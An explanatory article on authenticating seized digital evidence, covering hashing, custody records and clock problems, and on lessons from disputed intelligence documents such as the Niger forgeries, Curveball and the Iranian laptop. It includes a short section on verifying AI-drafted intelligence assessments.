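# Authenticating seized digital evidence, and what it teaches about verifying AI-produced intelligence

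## What it takes to authenticate a seized device

Authenticating digital evidence means showing that the files on a computer, phone or memory card are what someone claims they are. Police do this before a trial. Soldiers and intelligence officers do some of it, or none, after a raid, and the people the files incriminate often hire experts to repeat it. Since the early 2000s, governments have used seized or leaked files to support accusations about secret weapons programmes, support for guerrillas, planned coups and terrorism in Iraq, Iran, Colombia, Turkey and India. In each country, critics have questioned where the files came from or who had handled them. Intelligence reports produced with the help of AI now raise a related problem, because a commander who reads one may have no way to tell which parts are based on a real document.

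### Four questions that disputes run together

Suppose police take a laptop from an accountant's flat and find a letter on it that orders a bribe. Did anyone change the data after the seizure? Was the letter on the laptop before the police arrived? Did the accountant write it, or at least know of it? Did anyone pay the bribe?

Integrity means that data have not changed since a stated moment. A laptop's data may be unchanged since Wednesday but not since Monday. Authenticity means that the data are what people say they are and come from the claimed source. For the letter, this covers both whether it was there before the police came and what part the accountant had in it. Accuracy means that the content is true.

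Evidence for one of these is often worthless for another. If an intruder put the letter on the laptop a year before the seizure, it is a planted file (one that somebody else placed there to incriminate or mislead), but it can still have perfect integrity from the seizure onwards. If a careless officer opened the accountant's own letter and saved it again, the letter has lost its integrity but is still the accountant's. An authentic, unaltered letter may still be false, for example if it boasts about a bribe that nobody paid. And because people share machines, finding a file on a suspect's computer doesn't prove that the suspect knew about it. The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012), the handbook of the UK's Association of Chief Police Officers, advises searchers to consider whether a computer belongs to the suspect or to the whole family before they seize it.

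Practitioners do not always distinguish these terms. In the June 2025 draft of its *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US-based body of forensic practitioners, defines data integrity as the property that data are "accurate, complete, of high quality, and protected from unauthorized changes". On that definition, a file containing a false statement would lack integrity even if it were perfectly preserved, and an expert who testifies to integrity might seem to vouch for the content. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) uses "authentic" for evidence that an investigator can tie to the incident, and "reliable" for evidence whose collection and handling raise no doubts. When an expert calls a file "authentic" or "intact", it helps to ask which of the four questions the expert tested.

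### Copying a device without changing it

Williams points out that operating systems and other programs often alter, add and delete stored data without the user noticing. An officer who switches on a seized laptop for a quick look therefore changes the data on it. To avoid this, examiners make a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy of the storage device, and work on the copy.

An image holds more than the files a user can see. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with a logical backup, which copies only the files and folders that the system lists. Deleting a file normally just marks its entry as deleted, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. Disk space also comes in blocks of fixed size. A file of 7 kilobytes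 in a 32-kilobyte block leaves 25 kilobytes unused, and that space may hold part of an older file. Remnants like these, which a logical backup loses, can show that a document went through earlier drafts on the machine, or that it appeared there with no history.

To make the image, the examiner connects the drive through a write blocker, a device or program that prevents the examiner's computer from writing to the drive. A hardware blocker sits between the computer and the drive. According to *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, a Portland State University course page, it allows read commands and blocks commands to write, format or erase. Blockers can fail, and Kent and colleagues recommend testing them routinely because a new model of drive may use previously unused functions that write to the drive despite the blocker.

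The examiner cannot always work this way, because shutting down an encrypted laptop may lock its contents for good. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* accepts copying from the running machine in that case, since it may be the only chance to get the data. The machine keeps changing its data during the copying, so the copy may not match any single moment, a problem examiners call smear. File dates may also change. The examiner has to record each action in enough detail for someone else to separate the owner's traces from the examiner's.

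### What a hash shows

A hash is a short value that a program computes from data, and that changes if any part of the data changes. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits whether the input is a sentence or a whole disk. For the plain text "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", with no full stop or line break at the end, the hash is:

```
d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592
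```

Change "dog" to "cog" and it becomes:

```
e4c4d8f3bf76b692de791a173e05321150f7a345b46484fe427f6acc7ecc81be
```

Five of the 64 digits match in the same position. Chance alone would give about four, so the second value shows no visible sign that the two sentences are nearly the same.

Kent and colleagues have the examiner compute the hash of the original drive before copying, then of the copy, then of the original again. A match between the first two hashes shows that the copy is exact, and a match between the first and third shows that copying did not change the original. The examiner then prints the hashes or stores them on write-once media, since a hash in an editable file next to the evidence protects very little. MD5 and SHA-1 were the usual hash methods in 2006, but researchers have since built pairs of different files that share a hash under each of them. SWGDE now calls for a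 method that NIST approves, and its collection guidance recommends using more than one.

The protection starts only when someone takes the first hash. Suppose police seize a laptop on day one with the sentence about the dog in a file. On day two somebody opens the file and changes "dog" to "cog". On day three an examiner takes the first hash, which begins e4c4. If the file then stays the same, every later check by the prosecution or the defence will produce that value again, even in ten years. The match is evidence that the file hasn't changed since day three, but not that it was unchanged before then, because the later hashes would match the first one either way. A hash taken on day one would have begun d7a8 and exposed the change.

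An imaging tool may also be unable to read an entire drive, because some sectors are damaged or because ordinary commands do not reach some regions. In that case, as SWGDE notes, verification might not cover all the data on the device. Matching hashes then verify only the data the tool read.

### File dates and the device's clock

File dates can sometimes help account for the missing days. They are metadata, or data about a file, which also includes its author and the software that made it. Windows keeps three main times for each file: when it was created, last changed and last accessed. Copying a file to a new machine sets the creation time to the moment of copying but leaves the modification time alone, so a file can seem to have been changed years before it existed. This usually means only that someone copied the file, though it looks suspicious to a newcomer.

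All three times come from the device's own clock. If a laptop's clock runs 40 minutes fast, a file its owner saves at 14:40 gets a modification time of 15:20. If officers seize the laptop at 15:00, it will look as if someone tampered with the file in custody. Brezinski and Killalea therefore tell collectors to note the difference between the system clock and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and to state whether each time they report is local or UTC.

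That note describes the clock only on the day of collection. Someone with access to the machine could have set the clock back five years, saved a document and then corrected the clock, leaving the document with a five-year-old date. Kent and colleagues list altered file times among the ordinary reasons that timestamps are inaccurate, along with unsynchronised clocks and systems that leave out minutes or seconds. Examiners can look for side effects of tampering, such as a system log whose entries jump backwards in time, but a careful forger will also look for them.

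A better answer comes from a clock that neither the suspect nor the police control. To prove contact between two phones, Williams prefers the telephone company's call records to the phones' own logs, partly because investigators can rely on the company's dates and times. This is corroboration, which is support from a source that does not depend on the one being tested. An email provider's copy of the accountant's letter, or a backup that a separate server made a month before the raid, would not prove that the letter's content is true, but it would be better evidence that the letter was already on the laptop than any number of matching hashes taken afterwards.

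Authorship is even harder to establish. Windows shortcuts and the registry (the system's database of settings) may show that the letter was opened from a particular account, but they do not show who was at the keyboard, or whether anyone was.

### The custody standards and the editions in force

A chain of custody is the record of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Several organizations have written guidance for different readers on what a good one requires.

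British police guidance goes back to a draft that the Joint Agency Forensic Computing Group sent to chief officers on 20 March 1998, according to SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*. The fifth version, which Williams introduced in March 2012, has four principles:

1. Police and their agents should not change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to go into the original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence why it was relevant and what the effects were.
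3. Investigators should keep a record of every process they apply, so that an independent third party can examine those processes and get the same result.
4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for seeing that everyone follows the law and these principles.

The prosecution has to show that the evidence is "no more and no less now than when it was first taken" by the police. This wording covers changes made after the seizure, but not what happened to the device before it.

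The association that issued the guide no longer exists, but the police standards entry for ACPO (2012) lists the guide as live. The UK's National Standards Assurance Board reviewed it in March 2021 and found it dated but still relevant. Horsman, in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, debates whether the principles remain wholly valid given how much the technology has changed. England and Wales now also have a statutory code, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2* (2025), which came into force on 2 October 2025. Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) interprets the code as requiring forensic units to show control over digital evidence from capture to disclosure, with tested tools and an unbroken record for exhibits and data.

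Brezinski and Killalea wrote RFC 3227 for system administrators who have just had a break-in. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in February 2002, and the task force's document history shows no revision since. RFC 3227 has the most concrete account of a custody record: who found, collected, handled and examined the evidence, and where and when they did so; who held it, for how long and how they stored it; and how each transfer happened, including the shipping number. Brezinski and Killalea also warn that people who collect evidence may have to testify years later.

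In NIST's Special Publication 800-86, a handbook from August 2006, Kent and colleagues ask for a log of every person who had physical custody of the evidence, what each did with it and when. They also ask investigators to store evidence securely, work only on copies, and use hashes to verify both the original and the copy. Where possible, one person at the scene should act as evidence custodian, with sole responsibility for photographing, labelling and recording each item. Kent and colleagues wrote the handbook mainly for organisations that respond to computer security incidents, and they state that nobody should use it as the basis for investigating crimes, so departing from it does not by itself break a rule of criminal procedure.

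The international standard, ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), requires auditability, repeatability, reproducibility and justifiability. A process is repeatable if it gives the same result in the same test environment, and reproducible if it gives the same result with a different computer or operator. The standard also separates spoliation, any change that lowers the value of the evidence, from tampering, which is deliberate. This distinction matters a good deal in court because an officer's mistake may leave a device in much the same condition as a forgery. The first edition is still current. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27037*, a page last updated in August 2026, records that ISO confirmed the standard unchanged in 2018 and that it does not cover analysis, admissibility or weight. The US adoption was reaffirmed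 in 2024, according to ANSI's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), while the British standards body lists its edition as current but under review.

SWGDE revises its guidance most often. Its list of current documents includes version 2.1 of the acquisition guidance, dated 5 August 2025, and version 2.0 of the collection guidance, dated 20 November 2025. The acquisition guidance calls for at least five entries each time one person transfers an item to another: the item's unique identification, who gave it, who received it, the date and time, and the purpose. It also lets examiners depart from best practice when circumstances require, as long as they document what they did and why.

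All five concentrate on what happens from collection onwards, so a laboratory could follow all of them exactly and still preserve a file that an intruder had planted before the device was seized.

### Reading a custody record with a gap in it

Here is a short invented record for the accountant's laptop, using SWGDE's five entries and a note of condition.

| Time (UTC) | From | To | Purpose | Item and condition |
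|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:40 | Desk in flat | Officer A | Seizure | Laptop, serial 5K-2210; switched off; photographs taken; bag sealed, seal 117 |
| Day 1, 11:15 | Officer A | Storekeeper B | Storage | Laptop 5K-2210; seal 117 intact |
| Day 2, 10:05 | Storekeeper B | Officer C | (blank) | Laptop 5K-2210; seal 117 intact |
| Day 3, 08:30 | Officer C | Examiner D | Imaging | Laptop 5K-2210; seal 117 missing, seal 131 in its place |
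| Day 3, 09:10 | Examiner D | (no transfer) | Imaging | Clock 6 minutes slow; write blocker on; all three hashes match |

Officer C had the laptop for 22 hours and 25 minutes. The record includes no purpose for that period, no place of storage and no explanation for the new seal, so it cannot rule out a change during those hours. Nor can the three matching hashes, because they begin afterwards. The gap establishes only that there was an opportunity to alter the data, not that Officer C altered anything, let alone wrote the letter about the bribe. It also does not weaken the evidence that the data have stayed the same since 09:10 on day three.

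Other evidence can make the missing hours matter less. If the laptop's log shows no start-up after the seizure, it is less likely that someone switched it on and typed, though someone could still have removed the drive and written to it from another computer. A copy of the letter on the email provider's server, dated a month before the raid, would make the missing hours nearly irrelevant to that letter, but it would not help authenticate other files on the laptop.

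The law usually doesn't require a perfect chain of custody. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007) quotes the legal writer Colquitt, who says the court must find a reasonable probability that the item is genuine and has not been tampered with. Rules differ by country, and in US federal courts a qualified person's written certificate of matching hashes can now replace live testimony.

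A record with no gaps still has a weakness, because the custodians write it. If the accountant's defence is that the police planted the letter, a tidy police log is a statement by the party under suspicion. Technical fixes are of limited help here. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes detecting an alteration from attributing it to someone, which requires digital signatures. It also cites reviews of proposals to keep custody records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Many of those proposals never left the laboratory, partly because they add so little when the party guarding the evidence must also prove its integrity. A simpler remedy is to take the hash at the scene and give the owner or a court a copy of the hash the same day. If the police later change the image, the other side can then show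 it.

### Military raids and the two uses of a device

Devices that soldiers seize rarely come with a record even as good as the flawed one above, most obviously because soldiers have so little time. Copying a one-terabyte drive at 150 megabytes a second takes almost two hours, and hashing the original before and after, as NIST's handbook asks, adds two more passes of about the same length. A raiding party may have only minutes, under fire. Soldiers may put phones and drives from several rooms in one bag and lose track of who owned each device. Someone may also switch a phone on immediately because it could show where the next target is.

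The problems grow after the raid. A device may pass from the unit to a field laboratory, then to a national agency and perhaps to an allied government, and each keeps its own paperwork, some of it secret. The people who handled it may be unable to testify under their own names. The owner may be dead, and so unable to deny that a file was theirs. The custody standards allow for hard conditions. The British principles let a competent person access original data if they can explain what they did, and SWGDE accepts documented departures. Raids fall short of these standards mainly because nobody was assigned to take notes.

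Soldiers and intelligence officers also need something different from what a court needs. US forces call their work on captured papers and devices document and media exploitation, and its purpose is to learn something while it is still useful. An analyst can act on a file of doubtful custody if intercepted calls and an informant support it, and can drop it if they do not. A court has to let the other side challenge the evidence, so it needs the unaltered original and a method that an opposing expert can repeat. Intelligence work tends to destroy that unaltered state, because every hasty search of the original device changes what is on it.

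The main question also differs between the two uses. A prosecutor with the accountant's letter needs to prove that the accountant wrote it, and for some charges, such as possession of a banned document, it hardly matters whether the content is true. The intelligence officer may not care who typed a list of safe houses as long as the safe houses exist. Officials can therefore reasonably find a seized file convincing while judges reasonably reject it. The same difference causes trouble when a government takes files it read for intelligence and presents them to the public, or to a court, as proof against a named person, because authorship then matters again and the notes that might have settled it do not exist.

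### From the device to the assessment

An intelligence assessment is a judgement for decision-makers, drawn from incomplete and often secret information. Suppose a seized phone holds a note with a lorry's number plate, a date and the name of a border town. An analyst combines the note with an informant's report and writes that the group will probably move weapons across the border that week, a conclusion that no file on the phone contains. An examiner can hash both the note and the assessment, but the assessment's hash would show only that nobody has edited the text since the analyst finished it. Whether the judgement is sound depends on the sources and on the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. Because an assessment deals in likelihood, it can turn out right or wrong regardless of how carefully the analyst made it.

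An AI-produced assessment is one whose findings or wording come wholly or partly from an AI system. How much of the work the AI does varies widely, and the appropriate checks depend on that amount.

Some systems only retrieve material. An analyst might ask for every mention of the border town in half a million messages and get forty results. Each result is easy to check because the analyst can read the message in the forensic image, and the phone's custody record still applies to it. It is much harder to check whether the system missed a relevant message, such as one calling off the trip, because the analyst won't see it in the results.

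Other systems infer conclusions that no document states. For example, a system might conclude from fuel receipts, call times and photographs that the phone's owner is a courier. No single file can confirm this, so a reviewer has to see which items the system used, test each for authenticity, and then judge whether they support the conclusion or would fit a travelling salesman equally well. A planted file can do damage unnoticed here, because it can affect the conclusion without being mentioned in the text.

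A system that only drafts puts judgements a person has already made into prose. This is mostly harmless, but the system can change "possibly" to "probably", drop a caveat, or add a plausible detail that was in nobody's notes. Comparing the draft with the analyst's notes line by line can catch these errors, but only if the analyst wrote the notes before the system wrote the draft.

In practice, one system may do all of this in a single request. When asked to summarise forty messages, it may add a linking sentence that no message contains, such as "the courier then reported to the commander". It has then moved from drafting to inference without anyone deciding that it should. A reader can't tell that sentence from the others in the finished paragraph without the assessment's provenance, which is a record of where each piece of information came from and every step that changed it. That record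 needs to be kept where nobody can quietly rewrite it, such as in an append-only log.

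## Judging documents by their contents: Iraq and Iran, 2002 to 2018

Intelligence services often receive documents with no custody record, or with one that the supplier keeps secret. A foreign service may pass on a text but not its source's name, or a journalist may get a folder from a stranger. Seals and hashes are little help then, so analysts have to judge the content by looking for errors and comparing it with other sources. The United States and the UN's nuclear inspectors judged much of the evidence about weapons work in Iraq and Iran this way.

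### The Niger letters

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One contained what the service called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons, according to the *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the report by the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission that investigated intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The CIA did not have the agreement itself, but part of the story matched reporting from 1999 that an Algerian businessman was arranging for Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican to visit Niger.

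An Italian journalist gave copies of the underlying papers to the US embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. An analyst at INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, grew suspicious almost at once. One of the accompanying papers described a military campaign against the world's major powers by an alliance that included Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for most of the 1980s. It also had the same odd stamp as the uranium papers. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies until January 2003. According to a declassified Justice Department exhibit, INR sent the CIA two messages on 12 and 13 January expressing concern that the documents were forgeries. On 28 January President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

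The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received the papers in early February, after weeks of asking. Jacques Baute, the French nuclear scientist who led its Iraq team, needed only hours and a few Google searches to establish that they were crude forgeries, as the former Reuters reporter Louis Charbonneau recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023). The errors included these:

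- A letter dated 10 October 2000 had the signature of a foreign minister who had been out of office since 1989, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*.
- One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.
- The agreement cited an out-of-date law as its legal authority.
- The letterheads, stamps and official titles were wrong, and someone had faked the president's signature.

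A calendar was enough to find the second error, and public records were enough to find the first and third. Checking letterheads and signatures requires genuine letters for comparison. The IAEA had some, and according to Voice of America it compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

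In *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a short paper dated 11 March, CIA analysts accepted the finding that the documents were not authentic but did not withdraw the wider claim. The agency recalled the three original reports in April. In June it told its director that, without them, there was no longer enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Exposing the forgery removed the main reason for believing that Iraq had looked for uranium, but it did not prove that Iraq had never done so.

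Tests like Baute's can expose a forgery through an error such as a wrong weekday, but they are much worse at showing that a document is genuine. A correct weekday proves almost nothing, because a slightly more careful forger would have looked it up. Some clues also disappeared when the State Department translated the papers into English, so analysts who worked only from the translation had fewer details to check.

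The Niger story also seemed to have support from another country. In November 2002 a French official told US diplomats that France, too, believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger. On 4 March 2003 the US government learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents.

### Curveball and the counting of sources

Something similar happened on a larger scale with biological weapons. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources, circulated almost 100 reports from him. Its officials regarded themselves as a "conduit" and made no attempt to vet him. The Germans would not let US officers question him, saying that he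 refused to speak to Americans and spoke no English. An American who met him briefly in May 2000 found that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. The WMD Commission later counted what each source had contributed:

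| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA judged them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his statements in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
| A fourth source | 1 | The commission called this source problematic, but the details are secret |

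The failure in the third row is perhaps the most embarrassing. Defense HUMINT had warned other agencies about the man five months before the estimate, but it never recalled his report or attached the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it concerned. By July 2002 they were using the report again.

Some CIA officers doubted Curveball himself, and on 19 December 2002 they argued about him with a weapons analyst who thought he was reliable. A memo written afterwards gave five reasons for believing him. His reports were detailed and technical. Other intelligence confirmed that places he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military papers that discussed "mobile fermentation". US contractors had reproduced his design, and it worked. Another émigré had reported that Iraqis filled munitions from a mobile plant.

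The first four reasons would also hold if a competent engineer had invented the story. He would know the buildings and could design a working plant. The CIA officer who led the case against the source argued similarly that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to a location, and that he could have got some of his knowledge from published material. Only the other émigré provided evidence that Iraq had built such plants, and he was apparently the man who later retracted his statements.

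One check contradicted Curveball before the war. He said lorries drove in and out of a site, but in 2001 two foreign services noted that images of it showed a wall across their route. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool satellites. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the six-foot wall. Travel records also showed that he had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site.

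By then his story had influenced other judgements. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had used it at the Security Council on 5 February 2003 without knowing about the doubts. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. After the invasion, US forces found two trailers, and Curveball said parts of them resembled the plants he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. Postwar investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

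Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one claim reaches readers by several routes and they count each arrival as further support. The WMD Commission warned that this can happen unintentionally when allied services share conclusions but hide their sources from one another. It can also happen inside a single agency, since most CIA reports gave analysts no way to tell whether ten reports came from ten people or from one person interviewed ten times. Readers of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary the president gets each morning, had the same problem, because a run of items on one subject felt like mounting evidence even when they all had the same source.

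The commission blamed the poor working methods of collectors and analysts, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed anyone's judgement. ElBaradei was harsher, telling Charbonneau in 2023 that he was still "stunned by the amount of deception and lies" from those who had argued for war. New standards for analysts could fix poor working methods, but not deception by advocates of war.

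### The standards that followed

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued common standards for analysis in June 2007 and replaced them in January 2015. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had minor amendments since. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, and the Iraq estimate would have failed most of them. The Iraqi examples below are from the WMD Commission.

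1. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible.
2. They must express and explain uncertainty. A warning that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding it.
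3. They must separate intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. Editors had removed phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's main conclusions.
4. They must consider alternatives. Most agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, and dismissed evidence that they were for rockets as an Iraqi cover story.
5. The work must be relevant to its readers and address the implications.
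6. The argument must be clear and logical. The CIA thought the tubes showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy reached the same conclusion while denying that the tubes were part of it, and the wording "most agencies believe" hid the conflict.
7. Analysts must explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Earlier estimates had Iraq possibly holding biological weapons, and in 2002 it definitely had them.
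8. They must make the most accurate judgements they can, and not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong.
9. They should use visual information where it helps.

For statements of likelihood, analysts must choose words from one of two sets:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
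| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale has no word for certainty. It expresses only how likely something is to be true or to happen, not how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that the chance of heads is even, while an analyst with one unvetted informant might call an attack likely with low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers tend to confuse the two.

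A companion order, ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source. The note should cite the most original version of the information that they can appropriately use. A source descriptor explains what affects the source's quality, such as access, motive, possible bias and the age of the information. A source summary statement assesses all the sources together, including which ones matter most and which "are meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". In a crisis, agencies can issue a product without full sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

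These rules would have helped with Curveball, though maybe less than one would hope. Endnotes alone might have made matters worse, since 100 reports from one man could have become 100 citations. A reader would learn that the reports came from the same source from the summary statement, which ODNI strongly encourages but does not require. Analysts must also take the descriptor for an intelligence source from the original report, so if the collectors never vetted him, the descriptor would reveal little. For material from a foreign service, the note may identify only the country, so notes citing two different countries could still trace back to the same forged letters.

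According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the standards can become a bureaucratic exercise and should also cover AI inputs and prompts. They are also limited because they mainly govern how analysts write and argue. Better wording might have shown Powell how thin the evidence was, but someone would still have had to ask about the wall.

### The Iranian laptop

The Niger affair also made it harder for the IAEA to use intelligence from its member states, because it renewed some states' suspicion of the practice, according to the interviewer in a conversation with Baute recorded for PNNL, a US national laboratory. By then the agency was considering a much larger set of documents of uncertain origin.

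In July 2005, US officials showed the agency's leaders material that they said came from a stolen Iranian laptop. That November, William Broad and David Sanger reported in the New York Times that the Americans had obtained it in mid-2004 from a source in Iran, who had received it from a second person believed to be dead. US officials disclosed little else about its custody.

The IAEA called the contents the "alleged studies". They ran to more than a thousand pages on converting uranium into a compound nicknamed green salt, testing high explosives and detonators, and fitting a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. The agency thought the payload was quite likely nuclear. If the papers were genuine, Iran had lied to inspectors for years.

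Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment that called the documents forged and the data fabricated. It confirmed some details, including names of people and organisations, but said that anyone could have found these and built a false story around them. It also complained that the files were electronic, that they lacked the security markings secret military papers would have, and that the countries that had supplied them would not let the agency give Iran copies of much of the material. The last complaint was fair, since it is hard to show that a letter is false without examining it. But Iran also admitted to testing two or three detonators at once, with a precision of about one microsecond, and said that the work had civil and conventional military uses.

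In 2009 the IAEA acknowledged that it had limited means of authenticating the documents itself, and said only that they were detailed and consistent enough that Iran needed to answer them. It went further in the annex to its report of 8 November 2011, judging the information "overall, credible". One reason it gave was that the papers were technically complex, consistent with each other, and included the routine correspondence of a working programme. More than ten member states had also supplied material, such as records of purchases, travel and payments. The agency had gathered its own evidence from satellite images, published research and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the secret network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran. It said all this material was consistent on the technology, the dates and the people involved.

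### What agreement between sources is worth

Agreement between sources is strong evidence when it would be surprising if the story were false. The IAEA's reasons vary widely by that measure. A forger could easily have found the correct names of officials, as Iran pointed out. Forging a thousand coherent technical pages would take expertise, which rules out a swindler like the one behind the Niger letters, but not a hostile state with nuclear scientists. Information from ten member states would be strong evidence if each had collected its own. The agency didn't say which states they were or where they got their material, so outsiders could not tell whether this was ten sources or another case like France and the Niger letters. The interviews are stronger evidence because the agency chose the questions and heard the answers directly, although the witnesses could have had motives of their own.

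Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer who had directed the agency's inspections in Iraq, focused mostly on recent work. In an article for Bloomberg in January 2012, he counted only three items in the annex about activity after 2004. Two came from unnamed member states, so outsiders could not evaluate them. The third resembled a two-page paper that the agency had received in 2009, about a device to start a nuclear chain reaction. Kelley wrote that ElBaradei had rejected that paper because it had no chain of custody, no clear source, no markings and no date. Kelley also recalled that the agency had received elaborate forgeries about Iraq in 1995 and identified them from mistakes in format and language. His criticism does not depend on whether Iran had a weapons programme before 2004.

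The journalist Gareth Porter rejected the laptop papers. In *Manufactured Crisis* (2014), he argued that Israel had probably forged them and passed them on through the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. He cited Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official, who said German intelligence had told him the material came from a member of that group whom the agency did not trust. Der Spiegel had published a different account in 2010, in which an Iranian businessman working for German intelligence collected the files and his wife took them out of the country after his arrest. How much trust the papers deserve depends heavily on which account is true, and the governments concerned have not published the records that could show this.

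Porter's best argument from content concerns the Shahab-3 missile. The drawings show a payload inside the missile's original cone-shaped nose. In August 2004 Iran tested the missile with a new nose shaped like a baby's bottle, which its engineers must have been designing for some time. Porter infers that an outsider who knew only the old shape made the drawings. This is a reasonable test because it checks the papers against something only insiders knew, but the result is not decisive. A secret team might have worked from the missile already in service, or other departments might not have told it about the redesign.

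A letter from May 2003 shows how hard it can be to judge a document that may be only partly genuine. An Iranian engineering firm had written it to another company, and the IAEA's copy had handwritten notes that linked it to the missile work. Iran acknowledged that the letter was real, but according to Porter, the Iranian copy had no notes. The IAEA thought the letter linked the documents to Iran, while Porter thought a forger had obtained an ordinary business letter and written on it. A well-informed forger starts with genuine material, so the names and date would be correct under either explanation. Only an examination of the notes themselves, for instance the handwriting or the ink on an original, could settle the matter.

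Errors need similar care. Niger's foreign ministry is very unlikely to have used the name of a minister who had left 11 years earlier, so that mistake points strongly to an outsider. Bad engineering is weaker evidence of forgery, because engineers on real projects also produce bad designs. Critics had relied on it when they called the green salt process in the laptop papers too crude to be real.

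### The 2015 assessment and the archive

As part of the negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to answer the IAEA's remaining questions, and the agency published its final assessment that December. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear bomb, and that some activities had continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills and capabilities. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

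Both camps could find support in the agency's findings. The agency confirmed the main claim, that there had been an organised programme. But it also judged the green salt design technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme, as critics had argued. Member states had alleged that Iran installed a large chamber for explosives tests in a building at Parchin, a military site. Kelley had long doubted that such a chamber would be useful for the tests described. Samples from the site contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency did not consider enough to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. However, the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals. By the time inspectors took the samples, Iran had spent more than three years altering the site, which the agency said had seriously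 undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of what Israel described as Iran's nuclear weapons archive. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented it on 30 April as 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 discs. The US government called the material authentic. Iran called it fake, as did Porter. Israel let journalists and outside experts see only documents it had selected, and no neutral observer had been present when its agents opened the safes.

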